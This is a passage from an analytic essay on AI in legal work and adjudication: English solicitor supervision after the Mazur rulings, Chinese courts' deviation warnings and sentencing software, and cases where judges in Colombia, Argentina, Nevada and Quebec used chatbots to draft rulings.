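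The SRA authorised a second AI-based firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. The firm analyses eligibility for visas and citizenship (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*). Mistakes there could be much more serious than in a debt claim, and the SRA's guidance for firms, *Effective supervision*, mentions deportation as a risk to consider when deciding how closely to supervise.

### Mazur: supporting litigation and conducting it

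The Legal Services Act 2007 makes it a crime for an unauthorised person to "carry on the conduct of litigation." The meaning of those words became important when the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys claimed legal fees from two people, Mazur and Stuart. Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) explains that another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, issued the claim online, and that Peter Middleton signed the particulars of claim although he had no practising certificate.

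In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2025), the High Court held that an unauthorised person could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision. This distinction is similar to the one between assisting a judge and judging. The ruling threatened the ordinary practice of firms and law centres that rely on supervised staff.

The Court of Appeal rejected the distinction in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026). It held that "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while "carry on" refers to directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. An unauthorised person may therefore perform any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf. The solicitor still carries on the litigation, provided that she supervises properly and remains responsible. Some work needs her approval in advance, but for routine work, regular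 meetings and checks on a sample may be enough. According to Coupland (2026), there will be no further appeal.

The tasks that the Act reserves are not necessarily the ones that need a lawyer's judgement. They include issuing a claim and serving documents, but the parties to the appeal largely agreed that they probably do not include giving legal advice, gathering evidence or writing to the other side. Software can easily issue a claim once the form is complete, whereas deciding whether to sue may take a lot of thought. A firm that kept only the reserved tasks for its solicitors could therefore leave the hardest decisions to software.

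### Whether the rule can carry over to software

The High Court's distinction would have been a problem for Garfield, since software that issues claims seems to do more than support a solicitor. Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI* reports that the solicitors' professional body raised this problem before the appeal, concerned about AI making key decisions that would count as conducting litigation if a person made them.

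The Court of Appeal's approach is easier to apply to software because it depends on what the solicitor does rather than on who or what assists her. If she can let a paralegal issue a claim under her direction, it is hard to see why she could not let a program do the same. But she has to be in control, which a program can make difficult.

Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, describes a system that chooses the next procedural step, writes the pleading and triggers the filing while a lawyer gives it only nominal review. He compares the lawyer to a fuse, which is there to absorb a failure and does not direct the current. He notes that the 2007 Act does not specify when software stops being the lawyer's tool and begins to run part of the litigation. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports the SRA's warning that it may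 act when an unauthorised individual makes the substantive decisions or sets the strategy. It would make sense to apply the same standard to a solicitor who lets a program do this.

Supervising a program is still different from supervising a person. An assistant who takes over a case may commit an offence, which gives him a reason to stay within his role, but a program has no legal personality and cannot be punished. In its guidance, the SRA also expects supervisors to discuss work directly with their staff, and staff to ask for help when they need it. A program might not indicate that a case is beyond its abilities, and it can cite an invented precedent in the same confident wording as a real one.

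Checking a sample of letters is good at finding common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If a program miscalculates interest in every letter, a solicitor will find the mistake in the first one she checks. But if five letters in a thousand contain a serious error and she checks fifty at random, she has only about a 23% chance of seeing any of the five. A sample without errors is reasonable evidence that the system usually works, but it does not help a client whose letter was wrong.

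### The duties a lawyer keeps

American lawyers have similar duties. The American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. According to the National Law Review's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* (2024), the opinion covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty towards courts, supervision and fees. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and cannot do. Katten's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* adds that they cannot leave their professional judgement to the software.

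ABA opinions are persuasive rather than binding, as the same JD Supra commentary notes, and state bars can take different positions. The Florida Bar, for instance, recommends that lawyers get a client's informed consent before giving confidential information to an outside AI program.

The English High Court dealt with the consequences of not checking in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which covered two cases involving false citations. *Misuse of AI* (2026), the SRA's warning notice, explains that the solicitor and barrister in the Ayinde case faced an application to make them pay wasted costs, and that the court referred them to their regulators. The court said that a referral would probably be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court, whether or not AI produced them. Supervising lawyers may also be in breach if they fail to review the work adequately.

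The Law Society Gazette reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. These reports are not findings of misuse, and nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. Pinsent Masons, a large international firm, reported itself to the SRA after twice misleading a court with output from an internal AI system, according to Știrile ProTV's *O consultantă în HR a câștigat un proces*.

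Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, said that nobody should use AI's work in the legal process without human checking. Vos, who heads civil justice in England and Wales, also sat on the Mazur appeal, where the court accepted sampling as a way to check routine work by human assistants. His rule for AI sounds stricter. If Garfield checks only a sample of its letters, the client will be the only human who has checked some of them. It is unclear whether that would satisfy Vos, since the client can verify the facts but not the law.

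### When checking costs nearly as much as writing

A common view is that software may do anything as long as a lawyer signs the result. To see what the signature adds, suppose a solicitor needs a skeleton argument citing eight precedents for a contested trial. She can write it herself or have a program draft it. The times below are invented, but they include time for a proper check.

| Task | Writing it herself | Checking a program's draft |
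|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Finding precedents, or checking those cited | 150 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Writing, or instructing the program and correcting its draft | 120 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Comparing the draft's facts with the file | None | 45 minutes |
| Total | 360 minutes | 310 minutes |

The program writes the draft almost instantly but saves her only 50 minutes, or about 14%. She still has to read the file in case the draft, like the summary in the café case, leaves out the most important fact. She also has to read the precedents, because even a real case may not support the point the program cites it for.

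She could instead spend ten minutes instructing the program and twenty skimming its draft, and then sign. The document might look the same, and for a fixed fee she would earn as much in half an hour as in more than five hours. Her signature makes her answerable either way, which is valuable to a client who needs to complain about her or claim against her insurance. But, like a judge's signature, it does not show that she considered the argument.

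As with judges, the prospect of blame mainly encourages a solicitor to check for errors that others are likely to discover. An opponent can discover that a case is invented by searching for it. The solicitor could have made the same search in a minute or two, so the court in *Ayinde* had good reason to be strict. But if the draft misses a good argument, the client may lose without anyone realising why.

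A letter demanding payment of an invoice takes much less time to check. A solicitor can compare the names, amount and due date with the invoice in a few minutes. Garfield also avoids the slowest check in the table by preventing its software from proposing case law. Sampling is therefore easier to defend for Garfield's reminders than for a trial like Taquidir's, with a counterclaim and four witness statements, where a solicitor should read the whole file.

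Solicitors must be able to justify their decisions to the SRA, so it can ask whether a solicitor rubber-stamped the software's work, whereas a litigant cannot ask this of a judge. The SRA's guidance suggests emails, file notes and time records as evidence of supervision. If the records showed only half an hour's work on the skeleton argument, the solicitor would have to explain why that was enough.

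## China's courts: what it costs a judge to depart from a suggestion

In some Chinese courts, a judge has to explain to her superiors why she did not rely on software, whereas an English solicitor may have to explain to her regulator why she did. China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, agrees with European lawmakers that AI assists and judges decide. But Chinese courts have also connected some of their software to the internal supervision of judges, so a judge who is free to ignore a suggestion may still face scrutiny from her superiors if she does.

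### The opinion of December 2022

Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion on the use of AI in the judicial field (2022) states that AI may not replace a judge in making a ruling, however far the technology advances, and that whoever makes the ruling is ultimately responsible for it. AI output can only be a reference "for adjudication or judicial supervision and management." The inclusion of supervision and management means that a judge's superiors may use the output too.

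Article 5 also gives "all users" the right to choose whether to use AI assistance and to stop at any time. This right belongs only to the person using the AI. A litigant who asks a court's chatbot for advice can stop using it, but when a judge searches for precedents with AI, the opinion gives the parties no right to make her stop.

The opinion lists the uses of AI that courts should develop. It classes finding similar cases and drafting documents as help with handling cases. It puts warnings that a ruling deviates from the usual standard under court management, along with software for preventing corruption.

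The opinion is a court policy rather than a statute. According to the University of Oxford, China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, and training in its use is neither mandatory nor systematic. The policy still stands, and Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

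### Finding similar cases

Inconsistent rulings are a long-standing problem in Chinese courts. In *SPC issues guidance on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions*, the Supreme People's Court (2020) announced that judges must search for similar earlier cases in certain situations, such as when no clear rule exists or when a committee of judges will discuss the case. They start with "guiding cases," which the Supreme People's Court selects and judges must follow. If they find none, they search that court's other rulings, then those of the provincial high court, and finally those of other courts above or at their own level. Reed Smith's *Discussion of the New SPC Guidance and its practical implications* (2020) explains that, except for guiding cases, rulings from the previous three years take priority.

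Software now does much of this searching and "pushes" the results to the judge. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) cites an official report from 2023 that more than 97% of Chinese courts used such systems, 91% used sentencing tools and 98% used generative AI. The last figure seems very high for that year, so the report may define generative AI broadly. The figures also count courts that have a tool and don't measure how often their judges use it.

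Judges must also search a newer database of edited cases that the Supreme People's Court has approved. It held 4,338 cases when the Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog on Chinese courts, described it. According to the blog, a judge may not base a judgment on one of these "reference cases" but may use it in her reasoning, apparently without citing it. A case could therefore influence the result without the losing party learning of it.

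*Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023) reports an experiment in which law students who saw earlier cases with harsh sentences gave significantly harsher sentences themselves. Seeing lenient cases had no significant effect. Most law students have no training in sentencing, so experienced judges may react less. But if they react in the same way, a search tool that tends to return harsh cases would affect sentences more than one that tends to return lenient cases.

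### Suggesting a sentence

Shanghai's "206" system assists prosecutors and judges from pretrial detention to sentencing. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, explain that the system suggests a sentence by comparing a new case with past verdicts across more than fifty variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven him. Prosecutors may show the prediction to a suspect to persuade him to plead guilty in return for leniency. Defendants make such pleas in 87% of criminal cases in China.

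Using data from Shanghai's prosecution service, Wu and Lin found that cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those recommended without it.

The difference of 10.2 percentage points is larger than the influence measured in Dane County, but the two figures measure different things. Prosecutors may have used the system more in routine cases, where judges would have accepted their recommendations anyway. The system also assists judges, so a judge may agree with a prosecutor because both saw the same number.

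Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that once prosecutors had seen the number, they found it very difficult to recommend anything else, even when the facts might have justified it. Loomis saw his scores, but defence lawyers in China have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecutor has used it.

### What happens after a warning

A deviation warning comes after the judge has drafted a ruling. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) describes the process, drawing on fieldwork and court documents. The software compares the draft with earlier rulings or internal guidelines and warns the judge if it differs too much. Some platforms also propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep her draft must first justify it to the court's leaders. One provincial high court described the change as a move from supervision by people to supervision by an algorithm.

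Court leaders already supervised judges before the software arrived. *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases* (Finder and Papagianneas, 2022) explains that, under rules from 2015, court leaders get involved in four types of politically or socially sensitive case. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, one type is a case whose outcome might conflict with a ruling of the same court or a higher one. Deviation warnings can find such cases automatically.

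Supervision has since become stricter. Fan (2025), in *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因* ("Mechanisms and Motives of Court Leaders' Supervision of Trials"), writes that since 2023 courts have promoted a system in which court presidents and division heads read and check draft rulings. He argues that this supervision also ties personnel decisions to the quality and efficiency of a judge's work. The person who reads a judge's explanation for departing from a suggestion may therefore have some influence over her career.

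Suppose the café dispute came before a court with a warning system. The judge hears the owner, believes her about the phone call and drafts a judgment for $1,600. The software issues a warning because courts have nearly always awarded the full invoice when the customer had no written proof of a discount. To keep her draft, the judge has to explain why she believed the owner to a division head who never heard the owner's testimony. She can avoid this simply by raising the award to $2,400.

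The warning has no legal force, but it can still influence the judge because choosing $1,600 instead of $2,400 means extra work and attention from a superior. A judge who is certain about the phone call will probably write the explanation, but one who is only fairly sure may decide that the $800 difference is not worth the trouble. The warning is therefore likely to have the most effect in close cases, where the judge's own impression of the witnesses matters most.

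The judge also risks less blame by awarding the higher figure. If she wrongly awards $2,400, she has made the same mistake as most of her colleagues, but if she wrongly awards $1,600, her superiors know that she ignored a warning. The software warns her only when she departs from the usual outcome, so it gives her no reason to check an award of the full invoice, even if she has not read the café's defence.

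American judges often override risk scores, but they can do so without a superior's approval, so their record is weak evidence of how judges would behave under this system. The arrangement also reverses the problem in *Morgan*, where the official who decided had not heard the argument. Here the judge has heard the witnesses but has to satisfy someone who did not. China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, comments that court leaders who review the content of a draft in effect share the judge's power to decide the case.

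This is less irregular in China than it would be in the United States, because China's constitution protects the independence of the court rather than of the individual judge. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2022 opinion, which places responsibility on whoever makes the ruling. If the judge changes the figure to avoid a review, she is responsible for a decision she would not otherwise have made.

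### Drafting with a language model in Shenzhen

Courts in Shenzhen use a language model to draft the reasons for judgments. *How do judges use large language models* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes how the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. The EU's AI Act would treat such a drafting tool as high-risk.

Because the judge decides first, she does not start from a machine's answer. Wu and Lin recommend this order as a safeguard for criminal cases. But Liu and Li argue that it can make errors worse by reinforcing what the judge already believes. If she has misjudged the phone call, the model will write a fluent explanation of why she is right. Liu and Li's experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence for this concern.

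Benchmark results are another reason to read the drafts carefully. Sprick reports that language models tested on Chinese law did very well at predicting the sentences courts would impose, but much worse at citing the right articles or applying them. Such a model may be better at predicting a court's decision than at justifying it.

Not every court follows Shenzhen's order. Luo writes that some experimental systems draft a whole judgment, including the verdict, from templates. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province called this "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room to add their own views. An earlier pilot in Suzhou, also in Jiangsu, drafted rulings on loans, employment and housing leases. Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings* reports a claim of 70% accuracy, which would leave judges with a lot to correct.

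Shenzhen's intermediate court says its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the provincial average, according to Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. The AI system covers 85 procedures, from filing to preparing documents, and courts in dozens more cities are due to adopt it.

If a judge works 2,000 hours a year, these figures imply that the average time per case fell from about 4 hours to 2.7. They don't show how much of the change is due to AI, or whether the judgments were any good. At 2.7 hours per case, an hour spent explaining the reasons for departing from a suggestion would take up more than a third of the time available for an average case.

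The Supreme People's Court's information centre made similar claims for the whole country in 2022. It said AI had cut judges' average workload by more than a third, according to Chen in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*. These are officials' assessments of their own project. The independent research by Luo, Liu and Li, and Wu and Lin looks more closely at how judges and prosecutors use the tools, but none of it isolates how often a deviation warning changes a ruling.

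### Consistency and control

Supporters see the warnings as a way to treat people equally, so that two people who commit the same theft don't get very different sentences because they appeared before different judges. *Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable* (2021) presented the warnings, together with automatic searches for similar cases, as part of an effort to unify standards and let people "feel fairness and justice in every judicial case." Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* adds that compulsory searches can help judges with difficult cases and help citizens predict what a court will do.

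The warnings could also expose corruption. If someone bribes a judge for a light sentence, the defendant has no reason to appeal, and the victim may not know what a normal sentence would be. Software that compares every draft with similar cases could flag the sentence as unusually light. This would limit how much leniency a judge could sell, though it would not catch one who took a bribe to choose the lower end of the normal range.

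Critics object that consistency is valuable only if the cases really are alike. Shuai (2020) argues in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度* ("The Practical Possibilities and Necessary Limits of AI Assistance in Adjudication") that these systems have trouble with complex and novel cases. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, warns that the systems limit judges' discretion and push judges' experience and training into the background, according to The Decoder.

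The case law may also stop developing. Suppose many judges privately think that sentences for stealing food are too harsh, but each follows the usual range to avoid a warning. Their rulings then enter the database as new examples of harsh sentences, and the next judge sees more agreement than there is. Giving priority to rulings from the last three years makes this worse, since earlier warnings are most likely to have shaped those rulings.

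Other critics are more concerned about who sets the standard. Luo found that internal court authorities often define what counts as a similar case. Fan (2025), in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* ("The Operation and Logic of Trial Management"), warns that court management in general can reduce hearings to a formality and put consistency with policy ahead of consistency of legal principle. Zheng Xi (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* ("Technology Companies' Participation in Judicial AI and Its Regulation"), argues that technology companies have in effect become participants in adjudication.

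The supporters' argument is strongest where a few countable facts largely settle the outcome, such as the value of stolen goods and the number of previous convictions. It is much weaker in the café case, where the result depends on whether the judge believes a witness. Even where consistency matters most, a judge could explain a departure in her judgment instead of privately to her superiors. The losing side could then read the explanation, and an appeal court could test it. This would still make unusual rulings visible, including corrupt ones, while giving court leaders less control over the result.

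### The guide of May 2026

Shenzhen's intermediate court has since worked with a local research institute, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong to write stricter rules for AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. The resulting guide, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* ("Guide to the Use of Agent Technology in the Judicial Field"; Meng and Liu, 2026), warns that judges may hand over too much to agents, for example by simply telling one to generate the judgment.

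The guide therefore prohibits agents from offering "ruling suggestions" or producing conclusions with one click, and it tells developers to block requests for them. The judge must decide which evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and who wins. The software must make her confirm each key decision before it continues, and it should also record how she reached the decision.

This gives software a narrower role than the 2022 opinion allows, and it should make it harder for a judge to sign a ruling without considering the case. But repeated confirmation can become a habit, especially for a judge with 744 cases a year. The guide also does not mention deviation warnings. A court could follow it by never suggesting a result in the café case and still warn the judge that $1,600 is unusually low, which would give her a fairly good idea of which figure would pass without a review.

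## Judges who let a chatbot write the ruling

Shenzhen's courts gave their judges a drafting model and wrote rules for using it. Judges in other countries have turned to public chatbots on their own, and higher courts have had to decide whether the rulings were still the judges' own. Colombia's Constitutional Court let one such ruling stand in 2024. An Argentine appeals court annulled another in 2025, but the province's highest court reversed the annulment five months later. In Nevada, a man sued a judge, claiming she had left her decision entirely to AI. He lost, and the court did not decide whether she had used AI. After a Quebec ruling cited invented cases, the province's courts listed the tasks that judges may not give to AI.

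### Four questions to ChatGPT

In Colombia, a mother asked her health insurer to waive the fees for her son's autism therapies and to pay for transport to them. When her request failed, she brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. In December 2022, a municipal judge ordered the insurer to do both. The insurer appealed, and a circuit judge upheld the order in January 2023.

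The circuit judge's ruling first set out his position, the applicable constitutional provisions, a 2016 precedent about another boy with autism, and his conclusion that the fees were a barrier to the child's treatment. He then announced that he would use AI to "extend the arguments" for the decision. The ruling included four questions to ChatGPT 3.5, with its answers. One asked whether a child with autism was exempt from the fees, and another whether courts should grant claims like this one. He wrote that he wanted to save drafting time rather than replace the judge's decision, and that he had checked the answers.

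Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). The court decided on its own initiative to examine the judge's use of ChatGPT. The main question was whether the judge had violated the family's right to a "natural judge", the one the law designates in advance to decide a case.

Under the court's test, AI may support a judge with administration, managing documents, and correcting or summarising text, but it may not replace the human reasoning with which a judge interprets the facts, weighs the evidence, gives reasons and reaches a decision. The ruling passed this test because the judge had completed his own analysis and reached his decision before he used the chatbot.

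One way to apply this test is to cross out the chatbot's text and see whether a complete judgment is left. Here one is, because the provisions, the precedent and the application to the boy's situation all come before it. But a judge could ask a chatbot for the answer first and then write the ruling as if he had asked last.

The Constitutional Court also took testimony from the circuit judge. He said under oath that he had made the decision himself, and compared using the chatbot to searching a library catalogue. American courts would be reluctant to question a judge this way after the 1941 *Morgan* ruling. Nobody could test his answer, which was also true of the assurance from Loomis's judge. His ruling is better evidence because he wrote it, including the full text of the questions he had asked the chatbot, before anyone had challenged him.

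The court still found that the judge had misused ChatGPT. One of its answers wrongly gave a 2015 law as the source of the fee exemption, and the error went into the ruling although he said he had checked the answers. Copying out the questions and answers was also not full disclosure. The reporting judge's office had tested ChatGPT and found that its answers changed depending on whether the user claimed to be a judge, claimed to be a student or gave no role.

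The court said that in future judges should not ask a general-purpose chatbot how to resolve a case. They may ask descriptive questions, such as what autism spectrum disorder is, but must treat the answers as risky and verify them. The court worried that searching and then verifying could leave judges with more work than before, as it nearly did for the solicitor checking a skeleton argument.

The Constitutional Court also ordered Colombia's judicial council to publish guidance within four months and to send the ruling to every court in the country. The council circulated the ruling with a short explanation (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024). The court found that the lower judges had not protected the boy enough, and extended his free transport, which had covered therapy sessions, to all his medical appointments. This correction came from an ordinary review of whether the result was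 right and had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

### The line left in the judgment in Esquel

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison for stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars from a home. The case against him depended heavily on footage from nearby security cameras. A police officer said he recognised him in the footage, and an expert compared the images with photographs of Payalef and his car.

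The defence had challenged this evidence, saying that it had never seen formal records of how the police extracted the footage and that the expert's report carried a different date from the one announced to the defence. Part IV of the judgment rejected both challenges. Immediately above Part IV was a line that the judge had evidently not meant to include: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

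Payalef's lawyer appealed over the evidence and the penalty but did not mention the line. The appeals court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, noticed it on its own. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), it annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

Six months earlier, the province's highest court had approved rules that let judges use AI for ideas and drafts. The rules, *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), require judges to review every result, protect personal data and never delegate a decision.

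Judge Estefanía, who wrote the first opinion, thought the trial judge had probably delegated the decision. Her main reason was that he had not disclosed that he used AI, which program he chose or what he asked it to do, so neither the parties nor the appeals court could trace his reasoning. The text also named people involved in the trial, which suggested to her that he had given their names to the program. She also reasoned that he would have noticed the line before signing if he had supervised the output properly.

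Judge Zacchino was more cautious. He accepted that the line alone was not enough to annul the judgment, and that a judge may properly use a program to re-edit a text. But he could not tell whether the judge had used the program to tidy his own reasoning or to devise the answer to the defence's challenges. Asking for a version "without citations" made that harder to determine because it removed the sources that a reader could check.

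Zacchino also found a mistake in part IV that deserved more than the footnote he gave it. The text described the video as "presented and reproduced" at the trial, but the prosecution never played it there. A judge who sat through the trial should have noticed this.

It is hard to say whether the judgment would have passed Colombia's test. The judge announced his verdict at the end of the trial, before he gave written reasons, so he may well have decided without any help. The word "re-edited" also suggests that part IV had an earlier version, which he may have written. But without part IV, the judgment does not answer the defence's objections to its most important evidence, whereas the argument in the Colombian ruling was complete without the chatbot's text.

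Giammalva Bonfigli notes in *Copiar y pegar* that both courts relied on the right to a natural judge. The Colombian court could find out more because the judge had disclosed his questions and testified about them. The Esquel judges had only a single stray line as evidence, and Estefanía acknowledged that without it they would never have discovered that the judge in their case had used AI.

### Why the annulment did not last

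The prosecutors appealed to Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, which reversed the annulment in March 2026 (*Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*).

Under the province's code of criminal procedure, a court can annul a judgment only if an irregularity seriously affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The Superior Tribunal held that uncertainty about how a judge had drafted his ruling met neither condition. An inability to reconstruct the drafting did not prove that a program had replaced the judge's own thinking.

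The Superior Tribunal also gave a broader reason. An appeal court reviews whether a judge's stated reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent. It does not review his private deliberation, which the law keeps secret. The Tribunal put AI in the same category as legal scholarship, precedents and conversations with academics, which may help a judge think but which he does not have to list. The rules on AI bind judges, but breaking them is a disciplinary matter and does not by itself invalidate a judgment.

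This does not mean the conviction was sound. The Superior Tribunal sent the case back to a newly composed appeals court to consider what Payalef's lawyer had actually complained about. His objections to the footage and the expert's report are open again, along with the false statement that the prosecution had played the video. An appeal court can correct that statement whether a person or a program wrote it.

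The Superior Tribunal's approach has a clear advantage over annulling every judgment that shows signs of AI use. Automatic annulment would force victims and witnesses through second trials even where the result was plainly right, and it would encourage judges to remove the signs more carefully.

But the court's two positions are hard to reconcile. It insisted that judges have a duty to exercise human control of AI that is "real, critical and prior" to the ruling, but also said that they need not account for the materials they used or discarded. If a judge keeps no record and nobody may ask what he used, the duty can be enforced mainly against judges who accidentally leave evidence of AI use in the ruling. A disciplinary body could perhaps ask questions that an appeal court may not, but the Superior Tribunal did not explain how far the secrecy of deliberation would limit them.

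### Phillips v. Parlade: suing the judge

T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sought damages from Mari Parlade, a Nevada family judge. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade had denied five of his motions together, calling them frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. Phillips said the motions did contain the heading, but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that AI had read the motions and missed the heading, and that Parlade had not looked at the result.

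This is weak evidence, because an ordinary keyword search could make the same mistake, and so could a staff member or judge who applied the rule too literally.

Phillips argued in federal court that Parlade had delegated all her decision-making to AI and that the ruling was therefore not a judicial act. He needed this argument because American judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits for damages over their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. The immunity has two exceptions, for acts that are not judicial and for acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction.

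Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade* on 12 August 2026. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes the order at length. Navarro considered whether the act was a normal judicial function, whether the events took place in Parlade's chambers, whether the dispute concerned a case before Parlade, and whether it arose from dealing with Parlade in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is clearly a normal judicial function, and Phillips cited no authority for his claim that using AI deprived Parlade of jurisdiction.

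Navarro did not find that Parlade had used AI. At this stage a court asks whether the claim could succeed if the allegations were true, and immunity meant it could not. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that Parlade relied on AI.

The ruling shows that judicial immunity depends little on who did the thinking. The test is the type of act, and a ruling is a judicial act even if nobody considered the merits. Although this sounds perverse, any losing party could otherwise sue a judge by alleging that she had used a chatbot. She would then have to prove how she reached her decision, and Justice Frankfurter thought that kind of questioning would destroy judicial responsibility.

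The decision should not carry too much weight beyond its facts. It comes from a trial court, and the plaintiff represented himself and had no precedent on his side. The court also did not address whether judges may delegate rulings to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* cites Eugene Volokh, the law professor who drew attention to the case, who points out that litigants can still appeal in the state courts, seek other legal remedies or file a disciplinary complaint.

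Phillips may also face consequences for trying. A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, who had recommended dismissing the case, issued an *Order to Show Cause*. It required Phillips to explain why the court should not declare him a vexatious litigant, a label that can restrict someone's right to file new cases.

### Quebec's list and an English disclosure

In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's ruling referred to cases that did not exist. The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee writes in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026) that the judge had used AI to write the ruling. Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts then adopted joint guidelines.

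According to Lee, the guidelines let judges use generative AI to correct, revise, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do administrative work, and to find information within a specified set of sources. Judges may not use it for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting reasons. The guidelines also say that a judge in doubt should not use the tool, and that judges cannot blame it for an error.

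Quebec's guidelines are much stricter than the approach in Shenzhen, where the judge decides and a model then drafts the reasons. They are also stricter than Chubut's, which permit AI drafts under human control. Still, they would not necessarily settle a case like Payalef's, because the leftover line is consistent with both a permitted use and a forbidden one. Quebec would allow the Esquel judge to write part IV himself and ask the program only to rephrase it, as long as he kept protected information out of the program, but would forbid him to ask it for the answer to the defence's objections.

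Lee criticises Quebec for not requiring judges to disclose that they used AI. A losing party will usually find out only if a citation turns out to be false, so lawyers have to check every case in the ruling. These checks can reveal invented precedents, but not whether a program chose between two real precedents or rejected a truthful witness, which are the uses the guidelines are meant above all to prevent.

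Judge Christopher McNall disclosed his use of AI in *Evans v HMRC*, a 2025 ruling by the English First-tier Tribunal on a procedural dispute over documents in a tax case. He wrote that he had used AI to summarise the parties' material, had checked the summaries and treated them only as a first draft, and had not used AI for legal research. He added that the decision was his own and that he was responsible for it, in line with English judicial guidance.

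The case was well suited to this because McNall decided it on written submissions, with no witnesses whose credibility he had to judge. Both sides could compare his account of their arguments with what they had sent him and see whether he had missed anything. Disclosure does not prove that a judge read the originals, but it gives the parties a specific question to raise on appeal. In Colombia, it also let the Constitutional Court examine and criticise the questions the judge had asked the chatbot. The Esquel judge disclosed nothing, so the appeals court had to guess at the chatbot's role in the ruling.

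### Four ways to hold a judge to account

These cases involve four routes, each of which asks something different about the judge.

| Route | What someone has to show | What it can achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal or review | The result or the stated reasons are wrong | Corrects the ruling | Colombia's court widened the order for the boy |
| Annulment | In Chubut, serious damage to a guarantee or concrete harm to a party | Cancels the judgment and may lead to a new trial | Esquel, until the reversal |
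| Discipline | The judge broke a professional duty | Punishes or corrects the judge | The Esquel judges sent the file to the Superior Tribunal |
| Damages | In the US, the act was not judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction | Compensates the person harmed | Phillips's claim, dismissed |

An appeal is the most useful remedy for most litigants, because it can change the result and they do not have to prove that anyone used AI. But if a judge signs a correct and well-argued ruling without considering the case, an appeal court will uphold it, even though the losing party never had the hearing that Fuller thought adjudication requires.

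Annulment could protect that interest, but it requires proof that is rarely available. Canada's Supreme Court considered an older version of the problem in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, where the trial judge had copied large parts of one side's submissions almost word for word. As Lee explains, the court held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. Courts presume that judges have done their job, unless a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently.

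Lee thinks that a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test, which seems too confident. A judge who copies one party's argument has taken text from someone who wants to win, and even that did not automatically invalidate the judgment. An invented precedent would be good evidence that the judge had not checked her own reasons. But a clean draft with real citations would give a reasonable observer little evidence of that, and the presumption would probably protect it.

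Discipline suits the problem better because it concerns the judge's conduct, whether or not the ruling was wrong. The Esquel appeals court referred the judge to the Superior Tribunal, which supervises the province's judges, and La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reported that he would face an investigation. A sanction would not help Payalef, though. The person with the strongest reason to complain therefore has little to gain from it, and may not know there is anything to complain about.

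Damages are the least promising remedy in the United States. If Navarro is right, a party could not win them even by proving that a program made the entire decision. The remaining options are appeals, which protect the parties, and discipline, which deters judges. Both work much better if judges have to disclose what they used AI for.

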